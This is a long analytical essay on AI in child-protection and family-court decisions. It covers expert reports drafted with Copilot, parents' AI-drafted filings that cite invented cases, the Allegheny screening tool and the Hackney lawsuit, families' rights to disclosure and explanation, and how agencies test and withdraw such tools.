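Expert reports, like social workers' notes, can be written by AI. In *Cornwall County Council v M*, the problem was in the reports of an independent expert, whose opinion would normally carry more weight than the council's own.

The council wanted care orders for three children. In April 2026 the court had found that the parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. By September the mother had returned to her country of origin and dropped out of the case. The father was likely to be deported, and wanted relatives in that country to bring up the children. An independent social worker had written five reports, including updates, on the parents and the wider family. The Transparency Project points out that commissioning an expert like this costs money and delays the case.

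The expert's first report did not mention AI. She later stated in writing that Copilot had played no part in her analysis and that she had checked everything. In the witness box, she said that AI had generated the whole of one report from her notes, according to *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), an account of the judgment by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both statements may be true, since the written one seems to have concerned an earlier report. But a lawyer who had relied on it would have been misled about the later reports.

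Two of the later reports still contained Copilot's drafting comments, including one that praised wording that kept the tone "balanced and analytical". The judge, Flexman, treated the comments as proof that nobody had properly overseen the reports' contents. The comment about withstanding cross-examination is also troubling because the court uses cross-examination to test an expert's opinion, and Copilot was polishing the opinion to pass that test.

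Flexman began with the ordinary duties of an expert in a family case. The report must identify who carried out any test, examination or interview it relies on, and the expert must sign a statement that the opinions are her true and complete professional opinions. These rules weren't written for AI, but the judge thought an expert might have to account for AI as she would for a third party's involvement, depending on how she used it.

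Flexman then turned to guidance that the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, published in January 2026. It classes using AI to correct grammar and spelling as low-risk, and experts may not need to disclose it. It classes using AI to generate the substance of a report as high-risk, and experts should tell the solicitors who instructed them before they do it. On this basis he accepted the expert's use of Copilot for transcription and grammar, particularly because it was a closed system with no risk of publishing the family's details.

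The judge accepted that there is a sliding scale between help with presentation and AI authorship, and that placing a report on it is not always easy. He also accepted that the source material was the expert's own and that she had not asked Copilot to write a report unaided. But the analysis, headings, structure and development of the argument had all come from AI, and the prose did not sound like the woman he had heard testify, so he could not place significant weight on her evidence.

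AI was not the only reason. Flexman also found that what the expert wrote and said lacked rigour and clarity of thought. The reports had other faults, and it was unclear whether these came from Copilot or from her notes. The case therefore cannot show how a court would treat a good expert whose conclusions AI had written up well. Judges will probably still cite it, because it appears to be the first English decision to examine an expert's use of AI in detail.

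Giving an unreliable report little weight is sensible, but it mostly harms people who didn't use Copilot. The father's hopes rested on his relatives, and a court that cannot rely on an assessment of them must either wait for another or decide with less evidence. The court also discovered the problem partly because the expert had carelessly left in two comments. Deleting them would have made the problem harder to find without making her reports any better.

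The Academy's categories count summarising information as low-risk, which doesn't suit family cases. An expert on parenting works largely from interviews. If AI summarises six hours of them and leaves out a grandmother's account of bringing up four children, the expert could reach the wrong conclusion even if she writes the whole analysis herself.

### What the other checks would cost

Requiring people to disclose their use of AI is the easiest check. Shortly after the Cornwall judgment, the Civil Justice Council recommended that experts declare whenever AI generates or influences the substance of a report. Its proposal would amend the Civil Procedure Rules, which do not govern children's cases, so the family courts would need their own version.

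In *M v F*, a 2026 family court dispute about a nine-year-old girl, the judge commented on Cafcass's use of assessment tools that its reports had not disclosed, according to Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F [2026] EWFC 187 (B)* (2026). Nothing suggests that those tools used AI, but undisclosed AI would create the same difficulty for parents, who cannot question a method they do not know about.

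A declaration takes a minute to write and can soon become a stock sentence. The Cornwall expert's written explanation was longer than most declarations would be, yet it gave little hint of what she later said in court. It would help more if authors had to say which passages AI had drafted and from what material, and to keep their notes and first drafts. That takes time, and authors will dislike giving the other side's lawyer drafts to cross-examine them on. But without the notes, a judge, like Flexman, cannot tell who made a mistake.

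Checking notes promptly takes social workers some of the time that the tools save. A council that wants notes checked within a day or two has to leave room for this in caseloads, and Parker argues for protecting the saved time for checking. The council could also send the note to the parent that week. Callum's mother would spot the supermarket mistake immediately, but she may also dispute things that are correct, and the social worker would have to leave out what Callum said in private.

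Having the expert write the analysis herself is the check that takes the most time, since the analysis is the slowest part of a report to write, but it is also the most worthwhile. Given an expert's notes and her conclusion, Copilot will produce a persuasive argument for it, and could probably have produced one for the opposite conclusion. An expert who writes the argument herself may find out halfway through that it doesn't work. She will also be able to explain it in the witness box, where the mother's lawyer can ask why she preferred one explanation of the bruises to another. No rule can exactly separate the expert's analysis from Copilot's contribution, because even headings from Copilot affect what she discusses.

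Lawyers should be able to ask how a tool works, but the witness often will not know. In *Abbott v MOD* (2026), the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could interrogate how it had reached its results. Long questioning delays the decision about the child and may not settle the matter, as in the hearing that julia507 describes. Much of this questioning is avoidable because the basic facts about a transcription tool are the same in every case. A council could ask its supplier once whether the tool fills gaps and when it deletes audio, then attach the answers to each statement that relies on the tool. Eichler describes the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal that the government require transparency reporting, which would make such answers easier to get.

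### When a parent writes with AI

Parents also use AI on their own documents, often with nobody to check the draft. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), which began when a father applied to see his baby son. The mother accused him of rape and other abuse. Neither parent had their own lawyer at the three-day hearing in October 2024, though the court appointed lawyers for the cross-examination. The district judge did not find the allegations proved to the extent that the father was a risk to the boy.

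The mother then sent the judge 60 single-spaced pages asking him to step aside, many of them repeating that "your judgment demonstrates bias". She later accepted that AI had helped her prepare the document, which cited invented cases as well as real ones that did not support her points. The judge stepped aside without hearing from the father or giving reasons, and a second judge overturned the first judge's findings simply because he had stepped aside.

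In December 2025 the Court of Appeal set aside both decisions and sent two remaining grounds of appeal to another judge. It saw no merit in the claim of bias, which was really a complaint about how the judge had assessed the evidence. By then the father's application was two and a half years old. The two judges' procedural mistakes caused most of the trouble, rather than AI. An angry parent could have written 60 pages without AI, though more slowly.

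The mother's written argument to the Court of Appeal had the same defects. It cited an invented case, *Re M (Paternity: Appeal by Mother)*. It also cited *Re B*, a well-known decision on the standard of proof, for the idea that a father who ignores letters damages his own credibility. The father's barristers pointed out the errors.

Baker, who gave the judgment, cleared her of any intention to mislead. He said AI can help people prepare their cases if they use it responsibly, but it is not "an authoritative or infallible body of legal knowledge". False citations waste the other side's time and money even when nobody believes them. Everyone, with or without a lawyer, must therefore make sure that the cases they cite are genuine and support their point.

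The first half of that duty is reasonable to ask of anyone, because a parent can search for a judgment for free on the National Archives website. The second half is much harder. The mother would have to read and understand a long judgment to see that *Re B* does not support her point, and she had turned to AI because she could not easily do that.

Parents who use free chatbots also risk their family's privacy. The Cornwall expert used a closed system, but a parent may be pasting a child's medical history into a public one. Solicitors Journal reports that in *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)*, where a father had used AI to draft his appeal, an Australian court warned about uploading family documents to public models.

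Someone in court has to check AI-written documents. In the Family Court's *Re A, B, C, D (Extension of assessment; Use of AI: hallucinations)* (2026), a care case in Bournemouth, a friend of the mother, an unregistered barrister, had filed a legal argument. The judge could not find some of the cases it cited, so he asked the lawyers present to look for them. The council, both parents and the children all had lawyers. In a custody dispute where neither parent has a lawyer, the judge has to search alone.

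## How parents and children can challenge AI-influenced decisions

In the Bournemouth case, the lawyers could look for the doubtful authorities because everyone had the document that cited them. Parents are worse off when staff used a tool in an office months earlier. To challenge a decision that the tool influenced, a parent has to find out about the tool, see its output and the records behind it, understand them, get false records corrected, question someone responsible, obtain reasons, and appeal. A parent who fails at an early step usually can't make use of the later ones, since a mother who has never heard of a score cannot ask what went into it.

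### The Hackneys

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a Pittsburgh-area couple who both have intellectual disabilities, have been trying to get through these steps for years. Much of what follows comes from their lawsuit, as Ward (2024) describes it in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*. The county does not comment on pending cases.

In October 2021 their seven-month-old daughter was refusing her bottles. A national formula shortage had forced them to change brands. Their paediatrician sent them to hospital, where doctors diagnosed the baby with dehydration and malnutrition. On 10 November someone told the state's child abuse hotline that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand that the baby needed feeding more often.

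A caseworker came five days later and asked Andrew how often he fed the baby. According to Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, he took the question literally and answered twice a day, though his wife, mother and sister also fed her. The lawsuit alleges that she was fed six to nine times a day and that the caseworker wrote down two or three. On 17 November a supervisor applied for emergency custody, writing that no adult in the home had recognised that the baby was not getting enough food. The county took her the next day. If the family's account is right, this was the same sort of mistake as the one about Callum's mother in the supermarket, but a person made it without using AI.

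The Hackneys learned about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool later. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, their lawyer, Robin Frank, said that when they asked their caseworker how to get their daughter back, the caseworker replied that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". The remark is second-hand. It is also puzzling, because investigating caseworkers were not allowed to know the scores, according to Associated Press' *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*. The caseworker may have seen something she should not have, or guessed, or the family may have misunderstood. The score might have helped settle this, but the county would not disclose it.

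In October 2022 Frank filed a disability discrimination complaint with the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Frank says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department has not published a result, and NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless child removals, doubts that the investigation is still going.

In February 2023 the girl was diagnosed with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste, and Frank said she had trouble eating in foster care too. In January 2024 a family judge allowed the county to seek a permanent home for her with her foster parents. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reports that the foster parents adopted her. The station's later report mentions only legal custody, which fits Ward's account better.

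The Hackneys sued in February 2024. On 31 March 2026, when the girl was about five, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*. The defendants are the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

The score may well have made no difference, since a report of a malnourished baby would probably have led to a visit anyway. The lawsuit also alleges that a nurse advised the caseworker against letting the baby go home because the whole family appeared to be disabled. If she said that, the prejudice did not depend on an algorithm. But the county has made it impossible for the Hackneys to rule out the algorithm's influence. Now that the suit is going ahead, their lawyers can ask for the score as evidence,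 more than four years after it could have helped them at the first hearing.

### Finding out

Agencies with very similar tools have made opposite choices about sharing scores with families. In 2022, when Allegheny was refusing to give families their scores, Larimer County in Colorado was testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's and planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, told the Associated Press that "we just really think it is unethical not to share the score with families". Douglas County, also in Colorado, said it would share scores on request, while Oregon did not share them.

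Oregon dropped its tool in June 2022 over concerns about racial fairness. It is unclear whether Larimer County kept its promise. In early 2023 a county spokeswoman said that the developers held the details of the variables and weights, so the county could not have told parents how a score was calculated. Late that year Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the ACLU, did not know of any agency that told parents or their lawyers the score.

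New York City is more secretive than Allegheny was. The Markup found that the city's child-welfare agency does not tell families, their lawyers or even its own caseworkers when the algorithm has flagged a case. The flag therefore cannot directly bias caseworkers, but lawyers also cannot learn about it by cross-examining them, even though it may be why a senior specialist ordered another round of interviews. The agency once refused a public-records request for the algorithm, saying that its release could endanger someone's life or safety. It has also never studied whether the extra review changes how often children are removed, because it considers such a study infeasible.

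The agency's argument that the tool only sets priorities has some merit. Agencies don't tell parents why an investigator opened one file before another, and few parents would expect them to. But unlike a supervisor's choice of file, the algorithm's ranking is recorded as a score, which the agency could easily give to parents.

Courts can be just as opaque about their use of AI. The Los Angeles and Riverside county courts in California are testing an AI tool that drafts orders and writes research memos, mainly in civil cases so far. According to the headline of CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), people won't know if the tool is being used in their case.

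United States law does little to help families challenge decisions influenced by AI. New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require government agencies to tell people about any automated tool used on them and let them contest the result. The federal government is funding new tools without the same requirements. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) lists "transparency and community trust" among the programme's objectives and calls for agencies to involve families in design and oversight, but its list of activities for grant holders does not include giving a particular family its score. A county could therefore hold public meetings about its model and still refuse to tell a mother what the model predicted about her.

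Article 26 of Europe's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people to tell them that it is being used. This duty is among those postponed to December 2027, and it covers child-protection screening tools only if they count as high-risk, which is doubtful.

Parents in Britain and the EU can also ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Callum's mother could use this right to get the social worker's notes and perhaps any score. But the council can hold back material that might expose a child to serious harm or reveal who made the call. A request helps most when the person making it knows what to look for.

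Children are even less likely than parents to find out that AI influenced a decision. If a screener closes a call because of a low risk score and the child stays in a violent home, nobody writes to tell the child that a decision was made. In England, a child gets a guardian only once there are court proceedings, and a closed call doesn't lead to proceedings.

### Whether the judge should see the score

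Allegheny County had a sensible reason for refusing to give a judge a family's score. It worried that the number would influence the case, and a judge could easily misread the number or count the same facts twice.

The best argument for disclosing the score is that it may be the reason the case exists. If a database fault or a father's treatment for depression produced the score, someone should be able to find that out. The score may also have influenced what an investigator wrote down.

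Still, disclosure might not help a parent much at the final hearing. Suppose a false alarm sends a social worker to a flat where she finds a child with broken ribs. No sensible judge would send the child home just because the visit should not have happened. Criminal courts sometimes exclude evidence that the police obtained unlawfully, but a family judge has to decide whether the child is safe now. Disclosure would matter most when the evidence is open to interpretation, like the feeding record in the Hackneys' case, or when the parents claim discrimination.

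These arguments are about different people, so they need not conflict. An agency could give the score and the records behind it to the parents' lawyer in every case, and let the lawyer decide whether to show them to the judge. The lawyer would probably tell the judge if a mother's score was based on another woman's jail record, but would probably not mention a high score based on correct records. This arrangement would work less well for parents without a lawyer, who would need somebody to explain what the score meant.

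Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's human services department, raises another objection to giving parents their scores. She worries that it could put people off seeking services. A mother who learned that drug treatment had raised her score could well tell her friends to stay away from the clinic. But her friends' concern would be accurate, and it would be better to stop counting treatment than to withhold the scores. The 2023 audit of the tool suggests that this change would reduce the tool's accuracy very little.

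Some courts deliberately show judges a different kind of risk assessment. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Bench Card* explains the structured questionnaires that the state's caseworkers fill in. Caseworkers repeat one of these every three months to assess whether a child in care can safely go home. A parent's lawyer can dispute the answers on such a form one at a time, but can't do the same with a score calculated from 126 weighted variables unless the county also supplies the variables.

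### Warnings instead of an explanation

The nearest American precedent is a criminal case. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, according to the eDiscovery Daily Blog. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

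On Loomis's appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether using the COMPAS risk assessment at sentencing violated due process, either because its secret method prevented defendants from challenging its validity or because it took gender into account. According to Midpage's summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state argued that Loomis had seen the report, including his scores and itemised answers, and could point out any mistakes.

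The court sided with the state. Judges may consider the score, but it cannot be the deciding factor, and they have to give other reasons that support the sentence. The report that contains the score must also carry written warnings:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The score describes groups of offenders and cannot pick out a particular person who will reoffend.
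- Nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population.
- Some studies had asked whether it rates minority defendants as high-risk too often.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

These warnings were all true and worth knowing, but it is hard to see how a judge was supposed to use them. They are the same for every defendant. They give her a reason to trust all the scores a little less, but she cannot tell from them how much less, or whether the score in front of her is wrong. A judge who reads the same five warnings every week will probably stop noticing them.

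In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought sentencing judges should explain on the record how they had assessed the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS, so that an appeal court could review their reasoning. She also objected to her colleagues' refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and understood it best.

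Loomis lost, but he had access to his score and the answers it was based on, which is much of what the Hackneys wanted. Because the Wisconsin court relied on that access in its decision, a parent in another state could cite the case to argue that due process requires at least as much. However, courts outside Wisconsin do not have to follow the decision, and a county would reply that its score was never evidence, while Loomis's was in the report the judge read.

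No American appeals court seems to have ruled on a predictive risk score in a dependency case, possibly because agencies keep the scores out of evidence. If a judge never considers the score, parents have no decision about it to appeal. Families would get a ruling sooner if a county tried to use a score in court.

### Records that are wrong, and records that mislead

Data-protection law in Britain and the EU lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. Callum's mother could use it to challenge the note that she "lost it with him", and she might succeed if the recording still existed. Without the recording, the council could reasonably say that it cannot tell who is right and add a line stating that she disagrees. Even a full correction would not automatically change the guardian's and psychologist's reports, which both drew on the note.

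Many of the records that parents complain about are technically accurate but may be misleading. Jasmine Mitchell, a student in New York, was investigated twice without a finding against her, and she blames the calls on an ex-boyfriend and a business partner. "I'm still in the database," she told The Markup. The city's model counts the calls about a child and their length in minutes. Because the calls were made, Mitchell has no factual error to correct, even if the callers acted out of spite.

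Social workers once visited Charity Chandler-Cole, a Los Angeles children's commissioner, because someone had reported that a grand piano was thrown at her nephew, though she didn't own a piano. She wonders whether an algorithm would consider how quickly they cleared her, or that a court had expunged a shoplifting offence from her teens. A right to correct errors doesn't help with either worry, because both are about how true facts are used. These parents need a rule about which true facts may count and for how long, and an individual complaint is a poor way to get one.

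### Someone who can answer

A lawyer can cross-examine an expert who used AI, though the Cornwall case showed how difficult this can be. It is hard to find anyone who can answer questions about a risk score. Brandon Nichols, who ran the agency using the Los Angeles tool, told the Associated Press that how it worked was "beyond our expertise and experience". He and officials at two other agencies referred detailed questions to the developers. The agencies' witnesses would presumably have to do so in court too, and few parents can afford to bring in a statistician from overseas.

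Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to let people get answers without going to court. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly serious way. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

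The organisation that used the system has to give the explanation, not the company that made it, so an agency could no longer send parents to the developers. But the right, like the rest of the Act, may well not cover tools that screen reports for investigation, because they may not be on the high-risk list. The families those tools flag get no reasons at present. Tools that draft judgments are on the list, so an Irish judge who based a care order on one would owe the parents an explanation, although judges already give parents reasons. National law can also make exceptions, and the right will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

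Article 86 also does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. An explanation such as "AI summarised the file and I then reached my own decision" could accurately describe the system's role without revealing that the summary had left out a parent's five months of sobriety.

The GDPR may offer more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian company. It held that such people are entitled to learn, in terms they can understand, which of their data went into the result and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but handing over a formula is not. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court reviews it and decides what the person may see.

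Andrew Hackney would want to know what his score would have been without his treatment history. In Europe, he could insist on an answer only if the decision counted as automated, which depends on the disputed question of whether the screeners "draw strongly" on the score. It seems perverse that a customer refused a phone contract might have a better right to an explanation than a father whose child has been taken.

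### "They have evidence, right?"

Dalton played down the algorithm's importance by pointing to later safeguards. "If it goes into court, then there's attorneys on both sides and a judge," she said. "They have evidence, right?" Brian Chor, who researches child welfare at the University of Chicago, disagreed. He said the chance of removal goes up once a family comes into contact with the hotline and an investigator.

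Both are right, but Dalton's point depends on what a hearing can correct. A judge can correct a factual error if someone disputes it, brings evidence and has time to make the case. The Hackneys had lawyers and attended many hearings. They claim in their lawsuit that a parenting coach and a disability specialist both reported favourably on them, and that the county never called either to testify. The family judge may have had good reasons for his decision that the lawsuit doesn't mention. But by January 2024 their daughter had been with the same foster parents for more than two years. Even a judge who by then thought the first removal was a mistake would have had to consider how moving her again would affect her.

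Factual errors are hard to correct on appeal. Pennsylvania's appeal courts must defer to the trial judge on what happened and whom to believe, according to a summary of earlier rulings in Midpage's *In the Interest of*. The rule makes sense where the trial judge has watched the witnesses, but it also protects a finding based on an inaccurate note. In March 2025 the state's highest court dismissed an appeal by parents who had lost their rights to five children, after deciding it should not have taken the case. A dissenting opinion from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2025) argued that the trial court's own opinions showed a lack of clear and convincing evidence.

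Parents sometimes win by challenging the quality of the records. In December 2025, the Washington Court of Appeals agreed with a mother in *In the Matter of the Dependency of R.M.A. & J.A.C* that some findings against her lacked support or relied on inadmissible hearsay, and concluded that the hearsay had made a material difference. Her lawyers could make that argument because the hearsay was in the record.

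Discrimination is harder to raise in time. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026), Pennsylvania is among the states whose courts hold that the Americans with Disabilities Act is no defence when the state ends parental rights. Under that rule, the Hackneys could not have protected their rights as parents even by proving that the screening tool penalised them for their disabilities. The remaining option is to sue the officials for money afterwards, as the Hackneys did and as another Allegheny family did in *Scholl v. Pavilonis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2025), though neither family first went to court for money.

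### The Dutch benefits affair

A case in the Netherlands shows how much harm an error can do before it reaches a family judge. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It demanded all the money back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which claims to check, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

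That October, Statistics Netherlands reported that 1,115 children of affected parents had been placed in care between 2015 and 2020. Later counts were higher, partly because the government had recognised more parents as victims. Many people took the figure to mean that the tax authority's mistakes had caused over a thousand children to be removed from their homes.

The number of child-protection measures among victims of the Dutch childcare benefits affair doesn't show that the affair caused them. Families who claim a lot of childcare benefit are more often poor and headed by a single parent, and such families face more of these measures anyway. When Statistics Netherlands compared the victims with similar families in November 2022, it found no sign that the affair had made the measures more likely. This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it doesn't rule out that debt was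 the deciding factor in some cases, because a few dozen of them could easily go unnoticed in an average. Someone would have to reopen the files to find out.

Dutch family judges reviewed their own part in the affair and reported in October 2022 that parents and children had not always had enough legal protection in removal cases. Judges had relied heavily on what child-protection agencies told them. They needed to question the agencies' requests more critically and insist on better evidence, which would require longer hearings. These findings suggest that hearings can't be relied on to catch earlier mistakes, even when trained judges meet the parents in person.

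More critical questioning by judges would have helped only partly. A judge who asked why a mother was so deeply in debt might have learned about the tax demand and wondered whether it was right, but could not have learned why the model had flagged her. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, the officials who checked the flagged claims were not told why either.

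## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing tools

A successful appeal changes one order, but the tool that misled the social worker stays in use in other cases. If a model gives too much weight to jail records, or a transcription tool adds words nobody said whenever the television is on, someone has to compare many cases to see the pattern. Only the body that buys and runs the tool can do this routinely, and it should start before anyone uses the tool on a family.

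### The federal model

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, contains some of the most detailed instructions for testing, monitoring and withdrawing AI tools. Its strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. Adding a reviewer does not by itself take a tool out of this class, because a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency could still argue that a risk score is not a principal basis for its decisions because it is only one of many things its staff consider.

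For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

- test the AI before deployment
- write an impact assessment and keep it up to date
- monitor the AI's performance and any harm it does
- train and assess the people who operate it
- arrange suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
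- let users and the public comment, where appropriate

If a use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance.

Agencies can avoid these requirements in two ways. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and people can opt in or out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to the White House's budget office and normally publish a summary. The exemption for pilots is a bigger change from the previous administration's policy than the waiver standard is. The earlier memorandum has the same wording on waivers, although Langevin (2026) calls the current standard more permissive in *Who Governs Government AI*, a comparison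 for the Federation of American Scientists.

The duty to discontinue also depends on an agency noticing and admitting its own failure. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required.

### Custody drops off the list

M-25-21's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes bail, benefits and medical diagnosis, but not child custody or child protection. Both were on the previous list, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. That list covered recommendations, decisions and risk assessments about adoption matching, child protective actions, custody, and whether a parent is suitable to keep a child.

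The new list is shorter overall, so its drafters may not have singled out children. It is also not exhaustive, and a tool that recommended where a child should live would probably meet the general definition. But someone now has to argue for including a custody tool, whereas under M-24-10 an official who wanted to exempt one had to justify this in a documented risk assessment.

The older memorandum was stricter in other ways. Agencies had to retest at least once a year, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and stop using a tool if they could not deal with its unlawful discrimination. They also had to let people opt out where practicable. Notice of AI's role would have been valuable to a family like the Hackneys. An opt-out makes much less sense in child protection, because parents with something to hide might be among the most likely to use it.

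Neither memorandum covers state courts or county agencies. Federal agencies rarely decide where a child lives, though one places unaccompanied migrant children with sponsors. The ten jurisdictions with federal grants for predictive models are probably not covered either, because they will run the tools for themselves and not on a federal agency's behalf. The Administration for Children and Families could close this gap by making the seven practices a condition of its grants.

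### A sequence for a family court

A court could adapt the federal steps to its own tools. Suppose one wants AI to summarise the files in care cases like Callum's.

| Step | What to measure | What should stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether anyone needs it | How long judges spend reading files, and what they miss | A better index to the file would do as well |
| Testing on local files | Serious omissions and false statements, for different kinds of family | More of them than the court said beforehand it would accept |
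| Impact assessment | Likely gains and harms, compared with present practice | No named person will accept the remaining risk |
| Independent review | Whether someone outside the project gets the same results | The results differ, or the supplier refuses access |
| Limited trial | Errors, time and decisions, with the tool and without it | Errors reach judgments, or checking takes longer than the tool saves |
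| Monitoring | The same error rates, at set intervals and after each update | A rate rises above the original limit |
| Suspension | Which past cases relied on the faulty output | The tool stays off until it passes the tests again |

Agencies easily skip the first step, which is to check whether they need a predictive tool at all. Allegheny's screeners needed help because a family's records were scattered across databases, and a page that gathered those records might have solved much of the problem. In Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, Claudia Megele, who chaired a network of principal social workers in England, similarly wanted councils to concentrate on automating chronologies and the sharing of documents such as court orders.

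### Setting the pass mark first

The best example of the second step is the English study that led Megele to comment. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body, built models with four councils, using three to seven years of the councils' records. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results, first published in September 2020. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment. Some versions also used the text of social workers' reports.

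Before starting the analysis, the researchers decided to count a model as successful if its average precision was above 0.65. Average precision is calculated by ranking the children from highest score to lowest. For each child who went on to have the outcome, the calculation uses the share of children down to and including that child who had it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If three children out of ten have the outcome and the model ranks them first, fourth and tenth, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.6. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, which was between 2% and 17% for these outcomes.

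None of the 24 models passed the test that Clayton and colleagues had set in advance. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers dismissed this as an "easy win" because most children are not at risk and a model gets credit for classifying them correctly. If they had chosen AUC as their measure afterwards, they could have reported ten successes.

On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children will have the outcome. Such a model would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40 of the 50. The flag is still informative, because 40% of flagged children have the outcome, compared with 5% of all children. So What Works was too harsh when it told social workers to consider whether such predictions were any better than guessing. But the rate among children without a flag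 is 4.1%, hardly lower than the overall 5%, and a busy social worker could easily treat a missing flag as reassurance.

The researchers described 0.65 as a low benchmark, but Allegheny's tool would almost certainly have failed it, since only about 55% of even its highest-scoring records led to a placement. Yet using a similar score in Colorado seems to have reduced injuries. A model that fails an accuracy test is a poor basis for automatic decisions, but it may still help a team that has other information, and only a trial can show whether it does.

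Current language models read a social worker's report far better than the methods in the 2020 study did, so its finding that text gave no consistent benefit is out of date. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, also said that staff turnover and changes in practice made old reports a poor guide to new cases. A better model does not solve that problem, and the outcomes it has to predict are still rare. Sanders said the code would be public, so a council could repeat the test with a current model before buying one. Many English councils have meanwhile focused on transcription, which has to be judged by a different standard.

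The error limit should be based on errors that change the meaning. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a transcript of an hour's visit with 1% of its words wrong has about 90 errors. Most will be harmless, but one could be an error like "lost it with him". Sargeant notes that speech recognition may be less reliable for some accents and dialects, so an average error rate can hide a failure for some families. A council should set a separate limit for each group of speakers it serves.

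### What a small pilot can show

Pilots tend to be too small to support the claims people later make about them. If an evaluator checks n summaries and finds no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After a clean result from 30 summaries, as many as one in ten could still have a serious omission. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, the evaluator would have to check about 300 summaries without finding any.

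The randomised trial in Colorado is a better model. Any county could hide the scores of randomly chosen families when it introduces a tool, then keep doing so for a small share of families to see whether the benefit lasts. But even the Colorado trial was too small to show whether the tool changed the number of removals, so a single court is unlikely to learn much about outcomes from its own pilot. Several courts would need to agree on what to measure and pool their results.

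Exempting pilot programs from the federal minimum practices seems a mistake, because a family in a pilot can lose a child just as permanently as any other family. There is a case for requiring less paperwork in a pilot, but not for starting one before deciding what would end it.

### How Illinois and Oregon stopped

Illinois's child-welfare department used a program called Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children from 1 to 100 on their risk of death or serious injury. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017). Two children under two had died after repeated reports of maltreatment, and the program had not rated either as high-risk.

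Two missed deaths are weak evidence against a model, because deaths are so rare that any model will miss some. Problems with the data and the alerts were better reasons to stop using this one. The state's records contained data-entry errors, and the system did not link investigations of a child to those of siblings or of other adults in the home. A Chicago Tribune report quoted by The Chronicle of Social Change described caseworkers as "alarmed and overwhelmed by alerts". They had been alerted that 4,100 children had at least a 90% probability of death or injury, and Gizmodo reports that 369 of these children had a score of 100%.

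Comparing predicted with actual rates, which is called checking calibration, would have exposed the problem. If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury. The check requires only a list of scores and a list of later events.

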